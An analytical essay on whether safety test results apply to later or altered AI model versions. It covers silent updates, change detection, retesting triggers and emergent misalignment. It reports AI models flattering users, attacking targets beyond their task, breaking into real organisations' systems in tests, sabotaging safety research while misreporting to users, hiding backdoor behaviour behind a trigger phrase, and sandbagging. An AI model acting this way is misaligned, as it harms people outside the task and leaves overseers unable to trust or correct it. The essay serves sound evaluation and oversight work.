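In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company soon withdrew it. According to OpenAI, results from tests before release, including tests of behaviour, had generally looked good. The few users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was wrong with the model, but OpenAI still released it.

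OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the live comparison over its testers' impressions.

The live comparison was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured whether people liked the new version, and people often like flattery. Anthropic's later choice between two versions of Mythos 5 had a similar weakness, since the company preferred the one its staff found more usable. If users like a fault, collecting more favourable reactions from them will not reveal it.

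Even a modest regression can affect many people. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published when it withdrew the update, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### GPT-6 Astra and the release that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and specifically better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The company's evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

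AISI got a less reassuring result in September 2026. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested harmful attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. If AISI ran both models equally often, these percentages require at least 48 runs of each. With 48 runs each, the counts would be 14 and 3. If the runs were independent and both models were equally likely to attack in this way, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

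Both sets of results can be correct. Refusing a user's request to hack something is different from not attacking anything unprompted. OpenAI's simulation drew on ordinary programming work, which may rarely give a model reason to attack, and AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. The 29.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often customers would see such an attack.

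It also combines propensity with capability, because the institute counted completed attacks:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in only 18%, the result would almost exactly match AISI's. (These attempt and success rates are invented.) Sol would be less dangerous because it was less skilled, not because it was better behaved. Completed attacks matter most to the people attacked, but a developer that wants to know whether its training made the model more inclined to attack also needs to count attempts.

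Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had regressed in honesty and in staying within its authorisation. This is a good outcome of testing, but it also shows a limit of comparisons between releases. Outside researchers usually never get to measure a model that a developer withholds because it regressed. Public releases can therefore improve steadily while training keeps producing versions that regress.

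### Did the behaviour come back in later Claude models?

Anthropic said in April 2026 that all the severe reckless incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions of the model. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests that should have been closed off from the internet but were not. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

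In a broad sense, the behaviour seen in early versions of Mythos Preview did come back. In both cases, a model went beyond its permitted limits to finish a task someone had given it. Anthropic also later found that Mythos 5 carried on despite evidence that the systems were real, much as the early versions tended to push past obstacles and warnings.

But the break-ins happened in tests where the models were told to attack something and had some reason to think that everything within reach was part of an exercise. Many of the Mythos Preview incidents happened while Anthropic's staff were using the model for ordinary work, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. The break-ins show that later models could do serious harm in a badly isolated test, but not how often they would do harm in ordinary use.

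These findings also don't refute the April claim, which compared versions of one model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 came from other training runs, so either could have a fault even if Mythos Preview really did improve between its early and final versions. The findings do make it less likely that Anthropic had also solved the problem for its later models, especially since it had left the training on boundaries out of Mythos 5.

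The break-ins also slightly weaken the evidence for the April claim, because the faulty tests dated back to April and Anthropic was not watching them closely at the time.

Opus 4.7 is an especially useful example because it had the best record of any model on ODCV-Bench, with no misconduct in 80 runs. Falsifying a report and breaking into a computer are different behaviours, and a model may avoid one but not the other, so the two results don't conflict. Misconduct may also be too rare to show up in 80 runs. If the three break-ins disclosed in July are all among the 141,006 cases of unintended internet access that Mowshowitz reports, they make up about one in 47,000, and a model that misbehaved at that rate would have a 99.8% chance of completing 80 runs without misconduct.

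## Is the version that was tested the version in use?

One product name can cover several versions, so a test result published under that name may not describe the model someone is using. Outside testers may have tested an early snapshot, or the provider may have changed something after release.

### What the outside testers had

Tests with human experts take a long time, so developers often start them before training ends. Early access also means that a warning such as Apollo's about Opus 4 arrives while the developer can still retrain the model. But the results then describe a model that customers will never use. In the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic marks these results as coming from earlier versions:

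| Test | Version tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' hacking tests | early snapshot | completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, failed on an industrial one |
| A partner's test of AI research skills | early snapshot | rediscovered 4 of 5 insights from unpublished work (Opus 4.6 found 2) |
| Andon Labs' simulated business | earlier version | more aggressive than Opus 4.6 |
| Comparison with other companies' models, using Anthropic's public auditing tool Petri | "significantly earlier version" | at or near the front on safety |
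| A partner's test of sabotage in safety research | two unreleased checkpoints | continued sabotage already under way in 12% of cases, then 7% |
| Expert trials on biological weapons | earlier snapshot without safeguards | saved experts meaningful time, but gave no rare, crucial insights |
| Welfare interviews by Eleos AI Research | two intermediate snapshots | calm about its situation, uncertain about its own experience |
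| Assessment by a psychiatrist | early snapshot | relatively healthy personality, some anxiety |

A skill found in an early snapshot probably remains in the released model, but a skill missing from that snapshot may still appear later. This happened when a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial simulation.

Behaviour could change in either direction between versions. Anthropic expected the final version to do better than the early one in the Petri comparison and, at least modestly, in Andon Labs' simulation, because the final version had improved on the company's internal tests. That is plausible, but the later checkpoint's 7% on the sabotage test was still about twice the 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, what it wrote for the user contradicted its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic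 gives neither figure for the final version, so readers have to guess how it would do on this test.

Anthropic ran one of its own tests, a simulated task that tempts a model to disrupt other people's work, on both versions. The final version took destructive action in 0.3% of runs and did better than the early version and every older model tested. Anthropic could not run its partners' private tests, so only the partners could have used them to compare the two versions.

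### AISI's tests of Opus 4.5

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and called it "Opus 4.5 Preview", which makes it hard to confuse with the released model. The snapshot played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but people who read a sample of the flagged runs found only false alarms. The snapshot often refused to help with safety research. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, about half as often as Sonnet 4.5.

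When the snapshot was unavailable, the researchers used the released Opus 4.5 for a single comparison. They considered it a fair substitute because the two had given very similar results on other measures of how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. This is useful evidence that the snapshot resembled the release in that ability, but it doesn't show that the released model would refuse as often or avoid sabotage as reliably as the snapshot.

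People can easily lose this distinction when they summarise such work. *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI's short web version of the study, correctly mentions a pre-release snapshot in its introduction but refers only to "Opus 4.5" when describing the sabotage tests. Someone who quoted only that description would attribute the snapshot's result to the released model.

### The highest score across several snapshots

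Anthropic ran several snapshots of Mythos Preview, including a variant without safeguards, through its automated tests of biological and chemical weapons skills, and reported the highest score on each test. This method is suited to checking whether a model is below a capability limit. If the highest score is below the level that would cause concern, the released model's score probably is too, and any error is likely to be on the cautious side.

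The highest scores across several snapshots don't describe the released model. Suppose one snapshot scores 80 on a virology test and 40 on a test of experimental design, while another scores 60 and 70. The published maximums would be 80 and 70, although no version achieved both.

Reporting the highest result is even less suitable for behaviour, because customers need the rate for the version they will use. If three snapshots refuse 70%, 85% and 95% of harmful requests and the company releases the one that refuses 85%, the highest figure makes the product look safer than it is. If the test measured a rate of misconduct instead, the highest figure would make the product look less safe than it is.

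Taking the maximum also inflates scores by chance. If five snapshots are equally skilled and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A developer that tested five snapshots of a new model but only one of its predecessor would report progress even if there had been none.

The maximum isn't a true ceiling either, because testers may have failed to bring out a skill, or the final checkpoint may be better than all those they tested. Anthropic's expert trials used only one earlier snapshot. The company was confident that the snapshot's dangerous skills were comparable to the released model's because the two had performed comparably on the automated tests. This check is sensible, but it can detect only the differences those tests measure.

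### What providers disclose after release

Even a test of the exact version released may soon be out of date. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety test to the model a company is currently serving. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. The change can be new weights, a new filter, or a different rule for routing requests between models.

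The researchers scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The 29 questions covered topics such as version names, lists of changes, and whether safety tests were linked to the versions being served. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

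Seven of the nine developers published safety metrics. Only Anthropic named a fixed, tested snapshot that customers could request through the API. Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some dangerous-capability figures in its Claude Opus 4.7 card were the highest results from several snapshots. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

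OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced them. OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so API users can't tell from the card whether the version they use is the one that was tested. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

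A single scorer can misjudge borderline cases, and Abraham and Bucknall did not measure how often a second scorer would have agreed. The zeros are more reliable than the companies' total scores, because one good counterexample would have overturned them. But the zeros measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still be serving exactly the model it tested.

Other companies that host a model can add differences. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also store the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

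### Ten releases under one name

Some API names are aliases, which the provider can point to a new model at any time. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. If DeepSeek had spaced them evenly, a safety test of "deepseek-chat" would have applied to the current model for about two months.

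DeepSeek published notes on these releases, but software that kept requesting the same model name would have received a different model after each one, whether or not its owner had read the notes.

Other changes happen without the company intending them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update altered the instructions given to the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X. It also cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that year, which made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

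### Fixed names, published changes and hashes

The simplest remedy is a fixed identifier, a name that the provider promises never to reassign to another model. Five of the nine companies documented one. Only two published a list showing which fixed version each alias currently pointed to. A fixed identifier protects customers when the provider plans to replace the weights, but they still have to trust the provider, and the promise may not cover changes to filters or hardware.

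Published lists of changes can cover the whole system. Eight of the nine companies published such a list, but only two explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for when a company must disclose a change or retest. Even a strict rule would not trigger disclosure or retesting for faults like Anthropic's until somebody at the company noticed them.

A content hash, a short code calculated from a file, removes some of the need for trust because changing even one digit of the file produces a completely different code. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available. A researcher who records the hash during a test can later request exactly the same version.

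Customers still can't tell whether the provider is running the model with the published hash. Secure hardware could confirm this without revealing the weights. *KNOX* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware calculates a hash of the weights and signs a statement that those weights produced a particular answer to a particular input. Anyone with the hash from a safety report could then check whether the answer came from the tested weights.

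A hash of the weights alone would not change if the instructions did. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a broader record for a public agency that uses a model to assess applications. Before the assessment begins, the processor signs a combined hash of the weights, the software that runs them, the prompt template, the scoring criteria and the security settings. An independent verifier compares this hash with a list of approved hashes that the agency has already published, so the agency can't quietly change the approved version afterwards.

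These designs rely on the hardware's manufacturer, and Abraham and Bucknall found no documented equivalent at any of the nine companies. A hash also can't show how much a change matters, because it changes as completely after a harmless correction as after a retraining that removes the model's caution.

### Detecting changes through the API

Outsiders can look for changes without the provider's help. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times. They do the same at a later date and calculate:

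S = average over tokens of |earlier mean log probability − later mean log probability|

These values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the computers process other people's requests at the same time. The researchers therefore mix the earlier and later replies, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often the groups differ by at least S. If they rarely differ by that much, something has probably changed.

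They tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. About 92% of the time, S was larger when they compared the original with an altered copy than when they compared it with itself. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but a lighter form of fine-tuning was hard to detect with any method they tried. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two existing methods.

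The researchers then monitored 189 models at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Their method needs probabilities, but only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. Frequent checks also require a strict threshold, because with a 1% false-alarm rate, hourly checks would produce about 88 false alarms a year for a model that never changed.

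*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its ordinary output. The researchers set the API to choose the most likely token every time. Most inputs then always get the same reply, but a few produce a near tie between two tokens, so the reply varies. The researchers find these inputs by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one reply. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. If the two tokens were equally likely and the model had not changed, ten identical replies in a row would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers tried the method on 131 API services covering 78 models, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods.

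Neither method identifies the cause of a change. New hardware, lower precision and a retrained model could all produce the same result. Both methods might miss a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests, because the test inputs are harmless. They also compare a model only with its own past, so a customer who starts monitoring after release can't tell whether the model already differed from the tested one. An outside tester could check this by recording the replies of the snapshot it tests and repeating the comparison on the released model. A match would be good evidence that the tested weights are in use, but if the replies didn't match, the test results would need new evidence to support them.

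A tester who did this might also need the provider's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that banned benchmarking or restricted competitors in ways that could cover benchmarking. Cohere earned the highest percentage of the points available to it, but its terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of its concerns.

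## When must a changed model be tested again?

A customer who learns that a model has changed still needs to know whether the old safety results apply. Repeating every test after every change would be slow, because some tests take human experts weeks. Laws and company policies therefore set triggers, which are changes that require the developer to reassess the model or publish something new about it.

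Three large developers have written their own policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. In the United States, the main laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

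| Rule | Change that counts | What the developer must do | Who judges the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | A public release is "significantly more capable" than the models already analysed, or an internal model could pose significantly greater risks | Publish an analysis of that model's risks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025 version) | A new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or new conditions of use that make the old reports inapplicable | Assess dangerous capabilities and, where they are high, the safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
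| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025 version) | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Carry out a further risk assessment | Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice | Something materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable, such as new capabilities from post-training, new uses or a serious incident | Update the assessment and the report to the EU's AI Office, before release if the change was deliberate | The developer, supervised by the AI Office |
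| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a transparency report, which for large developers includes summaries of their risk assessments | The developer, by criteria in its own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | The developer |

In every case the developer is the first to decide whether a change is big enough. None of these triggers sets a numerical threshold, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance frameworks rarely tie words such as "material" and "substantial" to any measured change in behaviour. The two state laws are mainly about disclosure. They require a developer to publish what it found but leave most decisions about testing to the developer's own framework.

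### How Anthropic's trigger works

Anthropic's policy has the most detailed timetable. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all models that were publicly available on a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. If it publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must produce a separate analysis. It must also do this for an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and it has 30 days to publish that analysis.

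The internal trigger depends on risk, but the public one depends on capability, so the policy would not require a separate analysis if Anthropic released a model that was no more capable than its predecessor but behaved worse. The model would have to appear in the next Risk Report. If Anthropic released it just after a cut-off date, that could be about seven months away, because the current report could take 30 days to come out and the next one another six months. Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models, so customers would probably see some test results sooner. But the policy doesn't list tests that Anthropic has to repeat.

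The trigger worked as intended for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 and revised its conclusions about four kinds of risk. It left its assessment of chemical and biological weapons largely unchanged and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. It still believed the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. However, the decision to reassess was easy because the gain in capability was so large, and smaller gains are harder to classify.

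The choice of reference model matters a lot for those smaller steps. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic described the trigger as a comparison with the models in its last Risk Report. Under version 3.4, the comparison also includes any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a system card or another public document. The change probably dates from May, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had refined its approach to these updates.

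Suppose 5 points on some index count as a significant gain, and each release is 2 points better than the one before. The third release is then 6 points ahead of a fixed reference and sets off the trigger. No release sets it off, though, if each one gets a system card with its own risk analysis and then becomes the new reference. The new wording spares Anthropic from repeating an analysis it has just published, and the regular Risk Reports limit how long small gains can accumulate. But a series of brief analyses could still replace the thorough one that the total change warrants.

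Outsiders have little control over these judgements. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls that threshold "a very high bar". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review.

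Anthropic can change the policy too, and published five versions of it between February and July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

The older rules were more definite. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of post-training improvements. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's used a sixfold increase. These differences suggest that nobody had good evidence for any particular number.

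Anthropic's six-month limit was originally three months. The company completed one round of tests three days late, and found that the short interval made its teams run tests frequently instead of running them thoroughly or improving them. Fixed deadlines have this drawback, but an outsider could check whether Anthropic had met a three-month deadline much more easily than whether a model was "significantly more capable".

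### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code normally requires a developer to have independent outsiders test its models, and to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip both for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It makes this comparison separately for each major risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

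The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment and the developer found the risk acceptable.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

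- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in propensities and safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk.

The rule makes most sense for a smaller, cheaper model from the same family. If outside testers have established that a large model can't help someone make a biological weapon, paying them to repeat the tests on a weaker model from that family would probably be a waste.

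The rule is much less convincing for risks that depend on how a model behaves, because a less capable model can still have worse propensities. Anthropic decided that its sabotage case for Claude Opus 4 did not cover Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, because Haiku 4.5 showed more evaluation awareness. Under the Code, a difference like this should rule out the lighter treatment, but only if the developer has found it and considers it relevant. A developer using the lighter treatment still has to run its own evaluations, but it can skip outside testing, which is a good way to find differences the developer doesn't know about.

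Low benchmark scores can also mislead, because a model that deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous skills would meet the benchmark condition more easily than one that doesn't. Noisy benchmarks also make the condition easier to meet, because a developer can more easily dismiss a real increase as measurement error. The Code tells developers to allow a safety margin for such uncertainty but doesn't specify its size.

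The reference model may also be a poor choice. Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025, so it meets the condition on dates even though it never went through the Code's process. Apollo found that it schemed more often than Anthropic's Sonnet models when given a plain goal. A regulator could reasonably object to using it as the reference for loss of control, but someone would first have to raise the problem.

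### Six thousand examples of flawed code

Triggers based on computing power or capability share a more basic weakness. They can miss a small amount of post-training that changes a model's propensities without making it more capable. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user.

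The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example giving dangerous advice or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the changed model's rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how widespread the problem was.

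None of this would have set off a trigger based on compute. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use such a trigger for companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough guide, a company takes on the duties of a model's provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose each of the 6,000 examples was 500 tokens long and the original model had learned from 10 trillion tokens. If each token needs about the same amount of computation, the fine-tuning used this share of the original computing power:

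(6,000 × 500) / 10,000,000,000,000 = about 1 in 3.3 million

The threshold of one third is about a million times higher. The token counts are assumptions, but only a huge error in them would matter. A capability trigger would also miss this change, since learning to write flawed code does not make a model more capable. Anthropic's 2025 exception for very small patches also requires that nobody expects the patch to affect alignment. That condition helps only if people's expectations are accurate, and this result surprised many researchers.

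Inspecting the training data might not have helped much either, because the flawed code's effect on the model's behaviour depended on the apparent intention behind it. When Betley and colleagues kept the code but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a computer security class, the broad misalignment almost disappeared.

Later work found the effect with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Some of their models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Betley's team reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 in *Nature* in January 2026. OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect,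 so a small update can also make a model much safer.

These researchers deliberately chose bad training data. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied training closer to ordinary development. The company gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and it tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of runs. Standard safety training based on chat conversations made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. A developer that repeated only its chat tests after this training would have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem.

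Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless, according to evidence cited in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves. A large change can also have effects that a comparison with smaller models would not predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

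### Triggers based on behaviour and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability triggers** lead to a full new evaluation. A change qualifies if it shifts benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly alters what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives the model a dangerous capability it didn't have.
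- **Drift triggers** lead to updated documentation. The developer sends a large, fixed collection of prompts to the model after each change and measures how far the answers have moved, for example in their meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format.
- **Component triggers** lead to an entry in a public log within a fixed time. They cover changes to instructions, filters, tools, the routing of requests and the amount of computation the model may use for each answer.

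Capability triggers also cover one propensity, the tendency to refuse, which makes them better than a rule based only on skill. They could still miss emergent misalignment, because a model can refuse harmful requests as often as before and give worse answers to innocent questions. A drift trigger could catch this if the collection contained open questions like those Betley and colleagues asked. But under the proposal, drift leads only to new documentation. I think a large shift in answers to safety-relevant prompts should also lead to new safety tests, because nobody can accurately document a change they haven't investigated.

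Component triggers catch changes that don't alter the model's weights. When Anthropic replaced a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 and began sending some requests to another model, a test of Fable 5's weights would have shown no difference. Anthropic's policy already has a similar but slower requirement. If the company departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it must track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next Risk Report.

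A change to a model's instructions can justify testing it again, not just logging the change. In an experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied a system in which one AI agent repeatedly improves another. They planted misleading tasks in the system's tests, and the improving agent then added a lasting instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. Someone who compared only the latest version with the one just before it might have missed the problem, because both versions could have had the instruction.

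### False alarms and missed changes

The numbers in Abraham and Bucknall's proposal are only illustrations, and choosing real ones would be difficult. A developer that releases an update every week and checks 20 behaviours, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would get at least one false alarm in 18% of weeks if the checks are independent:

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

That is nine or ten needless investigations a year. If each investigation took weeks of expert testing, the company would soon release fewer updates, including ones that fix safety problems. It could instead lower the chance of a false alarm to 0.05% per behaviour, which would produce about one false alarm every two years.

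The stricter threshold makes real changes easier to miss. Suppose an update lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 93%, which means 40% more harmful answers. The table shows how often comparing the two versions would detect this change, depending on how many requests the developer gives each version.

| Requests per version | 1% false alarms | 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
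| 1,000 | 25% | 6% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 99% |

So if the developer runs enough tests, it can catch a change of this size with few false alarms. Automated tests cost little compared with expert trials, so it is reasonable to run a large automated comparison after every change and save expert trials for changes that fail it, for new capabilities and for tests at regular intervals. Signatories to the EU Code already agree to a version of this, running lighter evaluations at suitable points in a model's development and use.

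A changed model should be compared with the last version that went through full testing, because small declines in behaviour can add up unnoticed, just as small gains in capability can. The developer therefore has to keep that version usable, along with its instructions and filters.

Changing the tests would also require the old version, because scores on a new set mean little unless the old model takes it too. Developers may adjust their models until they pass a known set of trigger tests, while behaviour outside the set gets worse. To reduce this problem, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they accept that this would not eliminate it. They also propose a legal safe harbour for outsiders who do this benchmarking in good faith, which could depend on open methods, non-commercial aims and notice to the provider.

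Any fixed set of tests is also limited by what its designers thought of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so a retesting trigger based on its existing tests would probably not have fired. A broad measure of drift might have detected a change in the answers, but most updates are meant to change the answers, so someone would still have had to recognise the flattery as a fault.

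Automated comparisons also can't detect very rare behaviour or behaviour that needs a special cue. Betley and colleagues trained one model to show its misalignment only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it.

For such behaviour, an incident may be the most useful trigger for retesting. Under the EU Code, a serious incident or near miss involving one model can require a new assessment of a similar model that is on sale. By that standard, a break-in by one Claude model could be a reason to retest similar Claude models, including those that had not changed.

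## What testing would show that a behaviour was confined to earlier versions?

Developers usually retest a changed model to see whether the new version passes. To show that a behaviour was confined to earlier versions, they also have to test the old version, and show that the same tests would have exposed the behaviour in the new version if it were still there. No published case includes all of this evidence, but Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI have each tried to produce some of it.

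The company has retrained the coding assistant that sometimes deleted files its users wanted to keep, and now wants to say that only the old version did this.

### Before the first test

The company should start by writing down what counts as the behaviour and in which situations. The description should be specific enough for people to count instances, like "deletes a file the user wanted to keep, without asking, while tidying a folder" rather than "acts recklessly". The company should also decide in advance how to treat borderline cases, such as an assistant that deletes a file and restores it a minute later, because staff who decide after seeing the results may favour the new version without noticing.

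How misbehaviour is counted can matter as much as how it is defined. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, an AI evaluator plays the user and can rewind the conversation to try another approach, so a single run can have several branches. The researchers report whether the model misbehaved in the last branch, whether it misbehaved in any branch, and the average over all branches. A model that misbehaved only in the first of four branches would score 0%, 100% and 25% respectively.

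Publishing the plan in advance lets readers see what changed later. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised them after the release but before looking at the results, and then found two errors in their comparison figures. Correcting one of these raised the p-value for their method's advantage over OpenAI's usual difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer treat that result as a confirmed prediction. Without the registered versions, nobody outside OpenAI could have known how much the result depended on the correction.

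Next, the company has to fix the final checkpoint, along with its instructions, tools and filters, and record its exact version identifier.

Then it should confirm that the test catches the behaviour in the old version. If the old assistant deletes nothing in the test, a clean result for the new one is not evidence that the behaviour is gone. If the old version deletes a wanted file in 5% of test runs, sixty runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one deletion. If none appears, the company should suspect a fault in the test before it trusts the new model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that staff later saw in early versions, so the same tests could not have shown that retraining had removed it.

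### The same tasks, in many forms

Both versions should do the same tasks with the same tools, instructions and monitors. Li and colleagues recommend their benchmark for comparing versions and finding regressions, but not for estimating how often incidents will happen in real use, certifying a model as safe, or working out which part of the training caused a change.

The tasks should vary, because retraining may have fixed the behaviour only in the situations closest to its examples. Changing one thing at a time is especially useful. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios from four ingredients: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research could lead to the model's own replacement, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. They found that refusals depended mainly on the purpose, and that removing the threat of replacement made no overall difference. The company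 could similarly vary the type of file, the urgency of the job and whether the user is available to answer questions. If deletions remain only when the user is unavailable, the company can investigate that situation next.

New situations also add more evidence than repeats of old ones. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no misconduct in 80 runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, but the runs covered 40 jobs, each worded two ways. The researchers therefore counted 40 independent cases, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of jobs that would lead to misconduct at 8.8%. Counting 80 would have given 4.5%.

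People who know nothing about the training examples should write some of the tasks, and the company should keep these tasks out of training. It can use each held-out set only once, because if the new version fails and the company retrains it in response, those tasks have influenced the model.

### Restarting from old incidents

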